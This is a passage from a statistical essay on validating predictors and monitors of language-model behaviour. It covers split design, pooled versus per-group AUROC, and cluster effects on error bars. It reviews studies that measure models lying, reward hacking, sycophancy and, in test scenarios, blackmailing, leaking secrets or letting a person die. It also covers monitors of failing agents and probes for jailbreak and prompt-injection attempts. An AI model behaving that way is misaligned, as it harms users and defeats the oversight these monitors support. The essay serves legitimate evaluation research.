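We can check the formulas against real data. Fox and Monette (2026), in *cv*, a paper on cross-validation software, predict the mathematics scores of 7,185 students in 160 American high schools. In their model, the variance between the schools' average levels is about 2.4, and the unexplained variance among students within a school is about 36.7. By the argument above, the squared error should be about 39.1 for students in a new school and slightly more than 36.7 for new students in a known school. Their cross-validated errors were 39.2 when they withheld schools and 37.4 when they withheld students. Using the wrong split would have made little difference here because schools explain little of the variation.

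For language models, the share of each component depends heavily on what researchers measure. *DEPART* (2026) decomposes the benchmark scores of multilingual models and attributes 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding benchmarks to differences between models. Given a large table, an additive predictor's squared error would therefore be at least three times as large for a model with no known scores as for a single missing score. On reasoning benchmarks, the interaction between model and benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.119, about twice the 0.057 for models. The squared error there would be less than a quarter larger for a model with no known scores than for a single missing score. The gap would be small because the predictor would also do badly at filling in single missing scores.

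In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, differences between models explained 46–69% of the variance for five traits, including anger and agreeableness. For five others, including fear and openness, context explained 43–72%. So the harder kind of transfer can differ between traits within a single experiment.

### What a description of the new group can recover

The additive predictor has no information about a new behaviour except that it is new. Suppose it also has a feature of each behaviour, such as a rating of how much the behaviour helps a model complete its task. The behaviour effect then splits into a part that the feature predicts and a remainder. If the feature explains a share ρ of the variance between behaviours, A shrinks to (1 − ρ)A. With ρ = 0.75, A falls from 400 to 100, and the error on a new behaviour falls from 23.9 points to 14.5, the same as for a new context. Features of contexts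 shrink C in the same way. They reduce G only if they also explain why particular behaviours appear in particular contexts.

That calculation assumes that the predictor already knows how the feature relates to the rate. If it has to learn the relation from the other five behaviours, part of the gain disappears. For normally distributed features and a least-squares fit, the expected squared error becomes

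$$(A'+G+E)\,\frac{b}{b-1} + \frac{b}{b-1}\cdot\frac{p}{b-p-3}\left(A'+\frac{G+E}{c}\right)$$

where p is the number of features and A′ = (1 − ρ)A. The second term is the price of estimating the weights. With one feature, the error is 16.7 points. If two features are needed to explain the same 75%, it is 21.9, hardly better than the 23.9 for no features at all. With three, the denominator is zero and the expected error is infinite.

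Six behaviours can therefore support one fitted feature, perhaps two. More records barely help, because all the records of one behaviour share the same feature value. A predictor that uses prior knowledge instead of fitting avoids this limit, which is consistent with GPT-5's lead over the fitted regressions in Park and colleagues' test.

### When a random split measures the right thing

Many predictors will be used only on behaviours and contexts that are already in their training data. For example, a company may monitor the same agent on the same tasks every day, or want to fill gaps in a set of tests that it has mostly run. The first row of the table applies in these cases. Leave-one-behaviour-out would estimate the error at 23.9 points when the error in use will be about 10, and the company might discard a useful predictor as a result.

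Statisticians have long made this distinction for mixed-effects models, which represent clusters such as schools by random terms like $\alpha_i$. Fox and Monette describe two ways to cross-validate these models. The analyst can imitate a new cluster by withholding whole clusters and predicting without their random terms, which would be unknown. To imitate a new case in a known cluster, the analyst withholds single cases and uses the estimated terms. Rabinowicz and Rosset argue that researchers often avoid ordinary cross-validation for clustered data because they wrongly believe it is never suitable. They prove that random folds give an unbiased estimate when the new cases come from the same clusters. For other cases, they offer a correction that adds an estimate of the bias to the ordinary score. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends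 this work to classification and deep learning.

The choice of what to withhold can also change which predictor scores best. In Fox and Monette's artificial data on 20 patients, a higher dose reduces a patient's symptoms, but sicker patients receive higher doses. When patients differed greatly, a model with a single dose effect did very badly on withheld patients but relatively much better on withheld visits by known patients.

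Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes the same distinction for language models that grade essays and other texts. In simulated ratings by three models, a reliability coefficient rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the analyst treats those three as the only models of interest. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about how this panel of models would rate the texts.

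*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a split for familiar cases to test its monitor, which follows an AI agent step by step and warns when the run is likely to fail. The paper divides about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks so that every task in a test set also occurs in training. One benchmark has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, so the training data usually include hundreds of attempts at the task being tested. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. These figures estimate how well it would work for an operator whose agents repeat a fixed set of tasks.

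These results provide little evidence about new tasks, and Huang and colleagues state that performance on unseen tasks and agents remains unmeasured. The limit on false alarms also depends on the successful runs that set the threshold being exchangeable with later successful runs. Even then, it holds only on average, and it is not guaranteed for unfamiliar tasks. On one benchmark, the actual false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was between 10.8% and 13.1%.

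A random split can be unrepresentative even when the groups being predicted also appear in the training data. Withholding single scores suits Zeng and Papailiopoulos's aim of filling gaps in a table, but only 7.6% of the 59,408 cells in their raw table were filled, mostly for popular models on popular benchmarks. A random sample of the filled cells therefore does not represent the empty ones, and the error in predicting an obscure model's missing score could well be higher than the test error.

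A high score for known groups may also come almost entirely from recognising them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models to recall the catalogue identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, and trained detectors to flag identifiers that don't exist. The main split allowed the same identifier in both the training and test sets, and the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Recognising identifiers is useful when the same invented ones keep recurring, but Li and colleagues say that their data do not support an estimate for unseen ones.

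### The dispute over record-wise and subject-wise splits

Medical researchers argued over this choice in 2017. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared record-wise splits, which assign each measurement at random, with subject-wise splits, which keep all of a person's measurements together. The data came from smartphones carried by 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. A classifier's error under record-wise splits was about 2%, even with two people in the data. Under subject-wise splits, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% when training used 29 of the 30.

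Saeb and colleagues illustrate why this matters for diagnosis with an example of four people who have ten records each. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Under a record-wise split, a classifier can learn that 0.4 means healthy, because only one person walks at that speed. It will classify that person's records correctly every time, but the rule won't help it diagnose a new person. Saeb and colleagues also trained classifiers on simulated patients, tested them on ten more simulated people, and found that the subject-wise score was much closer to the true error. Of the 62 published studies they reviewed, 28 used record-wise splits. Among the studies that gave enough information, the median reported error was 5.6% for those with record-wise splits and 13% for the others.

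Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, set out his objections in Little and colleagues. His main argument assumes that each record is drawn independently from a mixture of people. Records then cluster by person but do not depend on one another, so a random split is valid, while a subject-wise split trains on one distribution and tests on another. In speech data from patients with Parkinson's disease, one feature had a different distribution in every withheld person than in the rest. Little concluded that subject-wise splits can make a predictor underfit, because the withheld person's data may contain an essential part of the pattern, and that this might partly explain the high error.

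The argument is sound for a fixed set of people, where the next record comes from the same mixture and so from someone already in the training data. This is the case in the first row of the table. But a diagnostic tool is used on people who were never in the mixture, so its training data will lack their part of the pattern, just as it did in the test. The smaller training set does cause underfitting, but the smartphone data suggest that the effect is modest. Training on 15 people instead of 29 raised the error from about 7% to 9%, while the record-wise error stayed near 2%.

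Little made a stronger point in warning that a subject-wise split does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy subjects are younger than the patients, a classifier can succeed by detecting age, and withholding one person at a time will not reveal this. Little suggested running both splits and looking for the cause of any large difference.

In reply, Saeb and colleagues defended subject-wise splits on the condition that subjects are a random sample of the target population. This condition is exchangeability again, and it is easier to meet with patients than with behaviours. Saeb and colleagues also conceded that developers who keep adjusting a method after seeing its test results leak information into it, however the data are split.

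Some later researchers report both scores. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, calls this the current best practice, on the grounds that record-wise splits overestimate performance and subject-wise splits underestimate it. But the two scores estimate different quantities, so they are not bounds on a single true value. For performance on a new animal, the subject-wise score is nearly right.

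The two scores can be combined when future cases are a known mixture. In the example with six behaviours and six contexts, suppose that 90% of future cases will involve known behaviours and 10% a new one, all in known contexts. The expected squared error is 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 570, or about 154, which gives a root-mean-square error of 12.4 points. The cases with new behaviours contribute more than a third of the expected squared error.

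## Scoring the predictions when there are few groups

A leave-one-group-out test produces forecasts to compare with measured results. The researcher must then choose how to score the forecasts, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. The table below scores a single set of nine forecasts from the worked table, which the additive predictor made with each of the three behaviours held out of training in turn.

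| Score | Calculated for each behaviour, then averaged | Calculated once over all nine forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | −0.43 |
| R-squared | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Mean absolute error | 25 points | 25 points |

The predictor gets a perfect score in the top left cell because it ranks the contexts correctly within each behaviour. But its pooled correlation, computed over all the folds together, is negative because it reverses the order of the behaviours.

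R-squared is negative in both columns because the predictor's squared errors add up to more than those of a baseline that always predicts the average measured rate. The baseline uses the average of the test records, which a real forecaster would not know, and it is very hard to beat within a single behaviour. The three pushback rates lie within 10 points of their average, so the baseline's squared errors add up to 200, against about 4,219 for the predictor, and R-squared is −20.1. Over all nine records, the baseline's total is 3,750 because it also includes the differences between behaviours. A group with little internal variation can therefore have an enormously negative R-squared, which dominates the average when there are only three groups.

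The mean absolute error is the same in both columns only because each behaviour has three records. If pushback had 300 records, the pooled error would be close to 37.5 points, which is the error for pushback alone.

A developer who can test a new behaviour in only a few contexts needs to know where it is most common, so the relevant score is the correlation within that behaviour. Someone deciding whether the behaviour is rare enough to release the model needs to know how often it occurs, so the absolute error is more relevant. The pooled correlation mixes these two kinds of accuracy. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, warn that papers and software packages combine scores such as AUROC across folds in incompatible ways, usually without discussing the details. Two studies can therefore report scores that have the same name but were calculated differently.

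### When the training average moves the other way

The negative pooled correlation in the table is an artefact of withholding. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that it arises in any test that withholds one record at a time. If N records have the average μ, removing record j leaves a training average of

$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{N\mu - y_j}{N-1}$$

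The average of the remaining values falls linearly as the withheld value $y_j$ rises, so the two have a correlation of exactly −1 across folds. The same is true of group averages when the groups are equal in size. The three behaviours in the worked table have average rates of 60, 30 and 15, and the training averages when each is withheld are 22.5, 37.5 and 45.

This reversal would not occur in actual use, because one final predictor would make all the forecasts. The additive predictor would give any two new behaviours the same forecast in the same context, so it would not rank them at all. The absolute errors remain valid, because each comes from a predictor that had no data on the behaviour it was forecasting.

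Austin and colleagues show how strong the effect can be with a predictor that ignores its inputs and outputs the negative of the training average. On random data, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5, it scores 1. Ordinary predictors tend to make predictions close to the training average when the inputs are uninformative, so the bias lowers their scores. Logistic regression averaged 0.23 on random data. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which do this less, both averaged 0.48.

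The bias also affects tuning. A large penalty on the weights pulls forecasts towards the training average, and Austin and colleagues found that heavily penalised logistic regressions had an AUROC of 0 on random data. On real data about complications of a cancer treatment, leave-one-out selected a much weaker penalty than a corrected procedure did, and nested cross-validation did not remove the problem. This matters when there are few groups, because the predictor then often needs a strong penalty to keep it from overfitting.

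R-squared has its own version of the bias. With one record per group, a predictor that always forecasts the training average misses by N/(N − 1) times the distance between the record and the overall average, so its R-squared is

$$1 - \left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right)^2$$

Predicting each held-out group from the average of the other groups gives an R-squared of −0.31 with eight groups and −0.11 with twenty. A mildly negative R-squared therefore does not show that a predictor's inputs were misleading.

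Austin and colleagues' correction removes one more training record in each fold, with the opposite label to the withheld one, so that every training set has the same mix of labels. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Discarding a second behaviour from a set of six would remove a much larger share of the training data. For rankings, a remedy that discards no extra data is to score each fold separately, because a single fitted predictor makes all the forecasts within a fold. Austin and colleagues also found that rescaling each fold's forecasts to match its training data can create the opposite error. Rescaling gave one nearest-neighbour method an AUROC above 0.8 on random data with very unequal classes.

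### Ranking tasks or ranking runs

Pooled and per-group scores still differ when there are many groups. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied predictors that monitor an AI agent as it works and warn that it is about to fail. Published predictors of this kind often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. The researchers suspected that much of this performance came from recognising hard tasks, so they tested this on records in which a model had attempted the same task several times. Each group, which they call a unit, consists of one model's attempts at one task.

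In their example, one agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs, each with one failure and one success. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the ranking is right. In one pair this is reversed, so the ranking is wrong. The other 18 pairs are ties between attempts at the same task, and each counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, although within either task it is 0.50, no better than guessing.

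In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC over pairs from a single unit, $A_{\text{different}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that come from a single unit. A unit with $f$ failures and $s$ successes has $f \times s$ such pairs, and $w$ is the sum of these products over all units, divided by the total number of failures times the total number of successes. With two tasks, $w$ is 18%. With 500 tasks, half like the first and half like the second, it would be 0.07%, because the number of pairs across tasks grows much faster than the number within them.

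The share is the same in one of the real collections, which has ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. It is smaller in three other collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, so over 99.93% of the pairs in each of the four compare different units. On another benchmark, which tests tool use outside coding, the share was at most 0.16%. If a predictor on the 500 tasks went from guessing to perfect at telling failed from successful attempts at the same task, while its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

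On 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, a "difficulty oracle" that knows only each unit's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. A predictor that observed the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 and 0.543. After 20 turns, it scored 0.746 and 0.653 on the runs that lasted that long. These scores came from folds that withheld whole tasks, but a predictor can still recognise that an unfamiliar task looks hard. This can raise its pooled AUROC, which includes comparisons between runs of different tasks.

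The oracle also shows how distributional bias can enter a baseline. For the pooled score, the researchers calculated each run's failure rate from the other runs in its unit, so that no run was used to predict itself. Those rates would have misranked runs within a task. If one of ten attempts fails, leaving out the failed run gives a rate of 0/9, while leaving out a successful run gives 1/9. The failed run would get the lowest risk score, and the AUROC would be 0. For the within-task comparison, the researchers therefore used the unit's ordinary average, which makes every pair a tie.

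#### Groups with only one outcome

A within-group AUROC requires at least one failure and one success. Between 59% and 78% of the units in the main collections had only one outcome, so they contributed nothing to the within-task scores. Whether a unit has both outcomes depends partly on the number of attempts. If the true success rate is q, the chance of seeing both in r attempts is $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For a success rate of 0.9, this is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. The remaining units are weighted by their number of success-failure pairs, which gives more weight to tasks with many attempts and an even mix of results.

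Researchers must leave out the other groups when they calculate AUROC, but this can hide the most important cases. If a model lies in every trial of one context, AUROC is undefined for that context, even though a detector that misses every lie there has failed badly. Researchers can still report how many cases the detector catches at a fixed threshold, or compare the average forecast with the measured rate, because both are defined when every record has the same label.

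#### Two uses of the forecast

A high pooled AUROC is still useful for some decisions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With one model and two million tokens, choosing tasks by estimated success rate and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. On a second model's runs, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising attempts lowered the average number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Stopping early would have helped only if the monitor's within-task AUROC had been roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

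Most of these data come from coding, and the replay could not show how live agents would respond. The early signal was weak, but it strengthened later in the run in some collections, and across 17 models the failures of weaker models were easier to predict. Still, for any held-out context, deciding which contexts need more testing requires a score across contexts, while evaluating a monitor that must catch individual lies requires a score within each context.

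### Baselines and noise ceilings in a study of self-prediction

Most of these problems arise at once in Blandfort and Pawar's study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, knowledge, sycophancy, reward hacking, lying under pressure, and two behaviours of an airline's customer-service agent (breaking company policy and passing the customer to a human). The ninth, agentic misalignment, uses scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. The twelve model entries are six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models that were each tested with and without reasoning.

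The researchers compared fifteen prediction methods. For some, they asked the model about itself, giving it a description of the situation, its past results or the exact test items. For others, they asked the same questions about AI agents in general, asked a separate model to act as an analyst, or ran the model on newly written scenarios and counted what it did. Two methods used only data from the other models, either their measured rates or what they reported about themselves.

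For eight evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar divided the conditions into a development pool and a frozen test set. Of the 57 exam subjects used for sycophancy, for example, 34 went into development and 23 into the test. They chose the wording and settings of each method on the development pool, and cross-validated the fitted methods there with whole groups of conditions withheld. Then they scored the methods on the test set once. Most of the withheld groups are contexts, such as exam subjects or categories of airline policy. The cyber-security workspaces of the tool-misuse evaluation were a new domain, because all of them were in the test set. The study comes closest to withholding a behaviour with agentic misalignment, which had no development data, so they ran methods that needed no fitting on it, with settings chosen elsewhere.

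#### How noisy the target is

Even a perfect forecast of the true rates will not correlate perfectly with the measured ones. If the true rate in a condition is 0.30 and the measurement uses 20 questions, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.10. If the true rates also vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 0.10, about half of the variance in the measured rates comes from true differences between conditions. This share is the reliability. Its square root, here about 0.7, is the noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecast would be expected to reach.

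Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each pair of a model and an evaluation by simulating repeated measurements. They dropped six pairs with reliability below 0.5, and another nine because the model never showed the behaviour in any test condition, so there was nothing to rank. This left 93 pairs. The exclusions depend only on measured behaviour, so they can't favour one method over another. However, the correlations leave out some of the safest models on the evaluations where they never misbehaved.

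The table gives the average results for seven of the methods on the test set. Rates range from 0 to 1, and a negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

| Method | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model describes itself | +0.04 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Model acts in newly written scenarios | +0.14 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
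| Model predicts itself from the exact items | +0.24 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Same items, AI agents in general | +0.28 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact items | +0.35 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Average measured rate of other models | +0.53 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Which prediction methods do best depends on the score. Running the model in new scenarios has one of the lowest correlations but the second-lowest absolute error. Asking about AI agents in general ranks the conditions better than asking the model about itself, but has a slightly larger error. The average of other models is best on both scores.

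#### Why the average of other models matters

Without that last row, a correlation of 0.24 would look like modest self-knowledge. A model might say that it gives in more often on obscure subjects, and be right, but all models might do so. The average of other models measures how much of the pattern they share. If its correlation with a model's behaviour is $r_{\text{pool}}$ and the noise ceiling is c, then

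$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

estimates the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar put it at about 0.04 for knowledge and 0.10 for reward hacking, but at up to 0.97 for the airline policy evaluation. A failure to predict oneself means little in the first case, where there is hardly anything specific to know, and much more in the last.

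They then checked what each method added after controlling for the average of other models. Self-prediction from the exact items had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20. For the plain self-description it was 0.04, and the interval included zero. Even the 0.12 may not reflect self-knowledge, since a model might notice something in the items that the other models' average doesn't capture.

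Even when other models' results are available, the baseline does not always predict well. Blandfort and Pawar use it to separate variation shared across models from variation specific to one model, and do not require self-prediction to beat it. Its correlation on airline policy was −0.09, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only seven test conditions per model. On agentic misalignment its correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.56 for newly written scenarios.

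When predicting a frontier model with reasoning, the researchers left the same model without reasoning out of the average. The two share weights, so including it would have made the average look like a better predictor than it is for a truly new model.

#### What transferred after fine-tuning

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models to predict themselves, by fine-tuning each on records of its own answers to yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour. They measured how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirmative answer is "yes" than when it is "no". On 40 categories of question absent from the fine-tuning data, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose in all four models, for example from 0.46 to 0.93 in Llama-3.3-70B.

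Two problems limit what this shows. Fine-tuning changed the behaviour itself, most of all in Llama, so the researchers had to measure it again before scoring the predictions. The improvement also did not carry over broadly to the main evaluations. Self-reports about demographic bias improved in all four models, but in three of them the average of other models also became a better predictor, because fine-tuning had made those three models' behaviour more typical. After subtracting the improvement in that average's predictions, the gain in correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.29. There was no consistent gain on knowledge or sycophancy.

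A second kind of training taught models to predict a property of their next response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on categories withheld from this training rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19. Improvement on new categories in the training format was therefore poor evidence of improvement at a different kind of prediction.

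### Groups limit precision more than records do

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expected outcomes before scoring the test set. Nine came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not. The estimates that changed most between development and test were those based on the fewest conditions. Each test cell had between 7 and 33 conditions, so a correlation for one model on one evaluation could easily change with a different selection of conditions.

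Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when test items come from few sources. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test in which each template yields many variants of a problem, and recorded how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and one variant of each, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each.

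Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect. If each source supplies V records, and ρ is the correlation between records from one source, the variance of the average is larger than for independent records by a factor of about

$$1 + (V-1)\rho$$

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so the formula gives 7.7 for ten variants of each. The 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and adding more variants of the same ten templates could never raise that number above 14. The observed standard deviations differed even more than the formula implies, because the set with 100 templates used up a large part of the available pool. After accounting for this, Qiu used data from 15 other questions to predict a ratio of 3.49 between the two standard deviations, and the ratio in the withheld data was 3.52.

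Programming tasks from the same software repository are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 repositories, the typical ρ was 0.03 to 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

A predictor's errors cluster in the same way as the language model scores that Qiu studied. The earlier example had six behaviours, six contexts and variances of 400 for behaviours, 50 for interactions and 25 for noise. When a behaviour is new, all six of its errors share an unknown behaviour effect. If the effects are normally distributed, the squared errors within a behaviour have a correlation of (400/475)², or 0.71. The design effect is about 4.5, so the 36 squared errors carry roughly as much information as eight independent ones. With 600 contexts instead of six, the 3,600 squared errors would still carry less information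 than nine independent ones.

#### Error bars from a handful of groups

An ordinary confidence interval treats every record as independent, so it does not widen when the records come from fewer groups. In Qiu's mathematics data, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with ten. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resampled units rather than runs for this reason.

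Resampling whole groups needs a reasonable number of groups. Its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample contains that same repository and no information about how repositories differ. Widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from other data worked better, with coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated sets of mathematics problems. It still failed for a harder measure, whether the model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Qiu's data also don't show that a ρ measured on one model is right for another.

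The data used to estimate ρ must come from different sources than the test data. Qiu first separated templates within each difficulty level, then noticed that templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so most of the questions in the pilot data were also in the test data. A split with no shared questions left the results for single attempts unchanged, but reduced the coverage for 16 attempts from 80% to 76% on the ten-template sets. Part of that drop may be because the pilot had fewer distinct questions.

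The same question of what to count applies to Blandfort and Pawar's intervals, which resample the 93 pairs of a model and an evaluation. These pairs are not independent, since twelve entries face the same conditions and some share weights. For a claim about a new evaluation, the relevant count is nine evaluations at most, and arguably six, because the knowledge, sycophancy and reward-hacking evaluations all use the same exam questions and the two airline evaluations use the same recorded conversations. The main result does not depend only on the intervals, though, since the average of other models had a higher correlation than self-prediction from the exact items on eight of the nine evaluations.

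Cross-validation adds a further difficulty because its folds share training data. With eight groups, any two training sets have six of their seven groups in common, and each fold's test group is in the training set of every other fold. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of the variance of a K-fold score is unbiased for every possible distribution of data. They also show that simple estimators that ignore the correlations between errors can greatly underestimate the variance. Dividing the standard deviation of the eight fold scores by √8 ignores these correlations, so the resulting error bar may be much too short.

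#### How likely is the next group to be worse?

There is a simpler calculation that needs no estimate of variance. Suppose researchers test a fixed predictor, fitted beforehand on other data, on K groups. If these groups and the next one are exchangeable and no two scores are tied, each of the K + 1 groups is equally likely to have the worst score. The chance that the next group is worse than every group so far is therefore

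$$\frac{1}{K+1}$$

This chance is 1 in 4 with three behaviours and 1 in 9 with eight. Researchers need nineteen behaviours to bring it down to 5%. Adding more records per behaviour does not change these figures, but it does make each behaviour's score more precise.

The chance of a worse result is an average over possible sets of groups, and it doesn't limit how much worse the next score could be. It is also only approximate for leave-one-group-out, because each score comes from a slightly different predictor and the predictor used on the next group is fitted on all K groups. If the researchers adjusted the predictor after looking at the scores, the known groups are no longer comparable with a new one, and the real chance of a worse result may be higher.

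## Why random splits give higher scores

In a random split, nearly every group in the test data also has records in the training data. The predictor can therefore estimate roughly how common a behaviour is from its training records, an advantage that follows from the variance formulas. Experiments on language models have found that the training data may also contain records very similar to a test record, or that the predictor may learn to recognise which dataset or task a record came from and predict the label from that.

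### Close relatives of the test records

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large set of test tasks contributed by many researchers. Each record lists a model's family (one of six, such as GPT-3 or PaLM), its size, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the score. Under a random split, the best predictors were a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, both with an R-squared above 95%.

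A random split makes this prediction easy. If the test data include a model's score on a task with two examples in the prompt, the training data probably include the same model's scores on that task with one and three examples, so the predictor can interpolate. Ye and colleagues therefore built a series of increasingly difficult splits.

| Records that stay together | What the predictor must forecast |
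|---|---|
| None (a random split) | Single missing results |
| One model on one task | Results for every number of examples |
| One family on one task, with a fixed number of examples | Results for every model size |
| One family on one task | Results for every size and number of examples |
| A block of several families and several tasks | Every result in the block |

Performance fell and became more variable as the splits got harder. On the last one, R-squared was 86%.

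Even that split is not leave-one-task-out, because every model family and task in the test data also appears somewhere in the training data. If the test block pairs GPT-3 with a set of arithmetic tasks, the training data still contain GPT-3's results on other tasks and PaLM's results on the arithmetic tasks, so even an additive predictor could estimate an effect for every family and every task. Ye and colleagues list as a limitation that their main experiments test this kind of interpolation. Their neural network represents tasks by identity codes, which would give it no information about a new task. The 86% therefore measures how well the network predicts a large block of missing results when it has already seen other results for each family and task.

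In Ye and colleagues' random split, one of the five most predictable tasks was a modified arithmetic task on which models score near zero until they reach a certain size and then improve abruptly. Researchers have called such jumps unpredictable. Ye and colleagues suggest that the predictor's training data already included the jump, either in other models or in the same model with a different number of examples in the prompt. They still expect such jumps to be hard to predict from a description of the task alone.

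A random split can also hide differences between predictors. The neural network and the decision trees did about equally well on random records, but the network's scores fell less as the splits became harder. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference of this kind in 1.62 million leaderboard records. Its predictor ranks models by how well they should do on a given dataset, using identity codes for models and datasets as well as names, written descriptions and model sizes. During training, it randomly replaces identity codes with a shared "unknown" code so that it learns to work without them. The table compares it with an earlier method, ZAP, using a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

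| Test | ModelLens | ZAP |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores of known models on known datasets | 0.868 | 0.763 |
| New datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 |
| New models | 0.402 | 0.307 |

ZAP is slightly weaker than the other method in the first row, but it is hardly usable on new datasets. Each row uses different datasets and models, so novelty alone does not explain the drop from one row to the next. Within a row, both methods are compared on the same test.

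The most closely related items are copies and rewordings of one question. To guard against these, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) keeps all items from one source question on the same side of every split, and trains probes on four datasets and tests them on a fifth. Withholding a dataset is not always enough, because another dataset may contain the same text. In Fomin's collection of prompts, 10.5% were exact duplicates across datasets, all harmless. These copies stay in the training data when one dataset is withheld, so removing them would probably lower the score for withheld datasets a little. Fomin expects this to widen the gap between that score and the random-split score.

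### Source shortcuts

A source shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because it reveals which dataset, task or template a record came from. Fomin's study of malicious prompts is the most detailed examination of such shortcuts in probes for language models. It combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, of which 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or the output of software tools. The benign ones include ordinary questions and office emails.

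The fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 was on Llama-3.1-8B. On three other models, Fomin found that probes scored between 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) and 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model) lower on withheld datasets than on random splits. The random-split score was above 0.99 on all four models, so it did not show which probes would transfer badly. The Llama probe also scored 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets. Testing on a separate file from the same source as the training data therefore does not reveal poor transfer.

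#### When the source gives away the label

Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, leaving 17 datasets in total. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both. In the eleven single-class datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. For example, a probe could learn that prompts laid out like office emails are safe without learning anything about attacks.

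Fomin lists the size of each dataset and its share of malicious prompts. By my calculation from these figures, a predictor that recognised only which dataset a prompt came from, and used that dataset's malicious share as its score, would have an AUROC of about 0.97 on the whole collection. With a cut-off at one half, it would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly. It would have no share to look up for a withheld dataset, so it could not distinguish between the prompts in it.

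Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each represents a single concept. With the raw final-layer activations, the accuracy was 89.1%. The probe could therefore have used a shortcut based on recognising the dataset, but these results don't show that it did.

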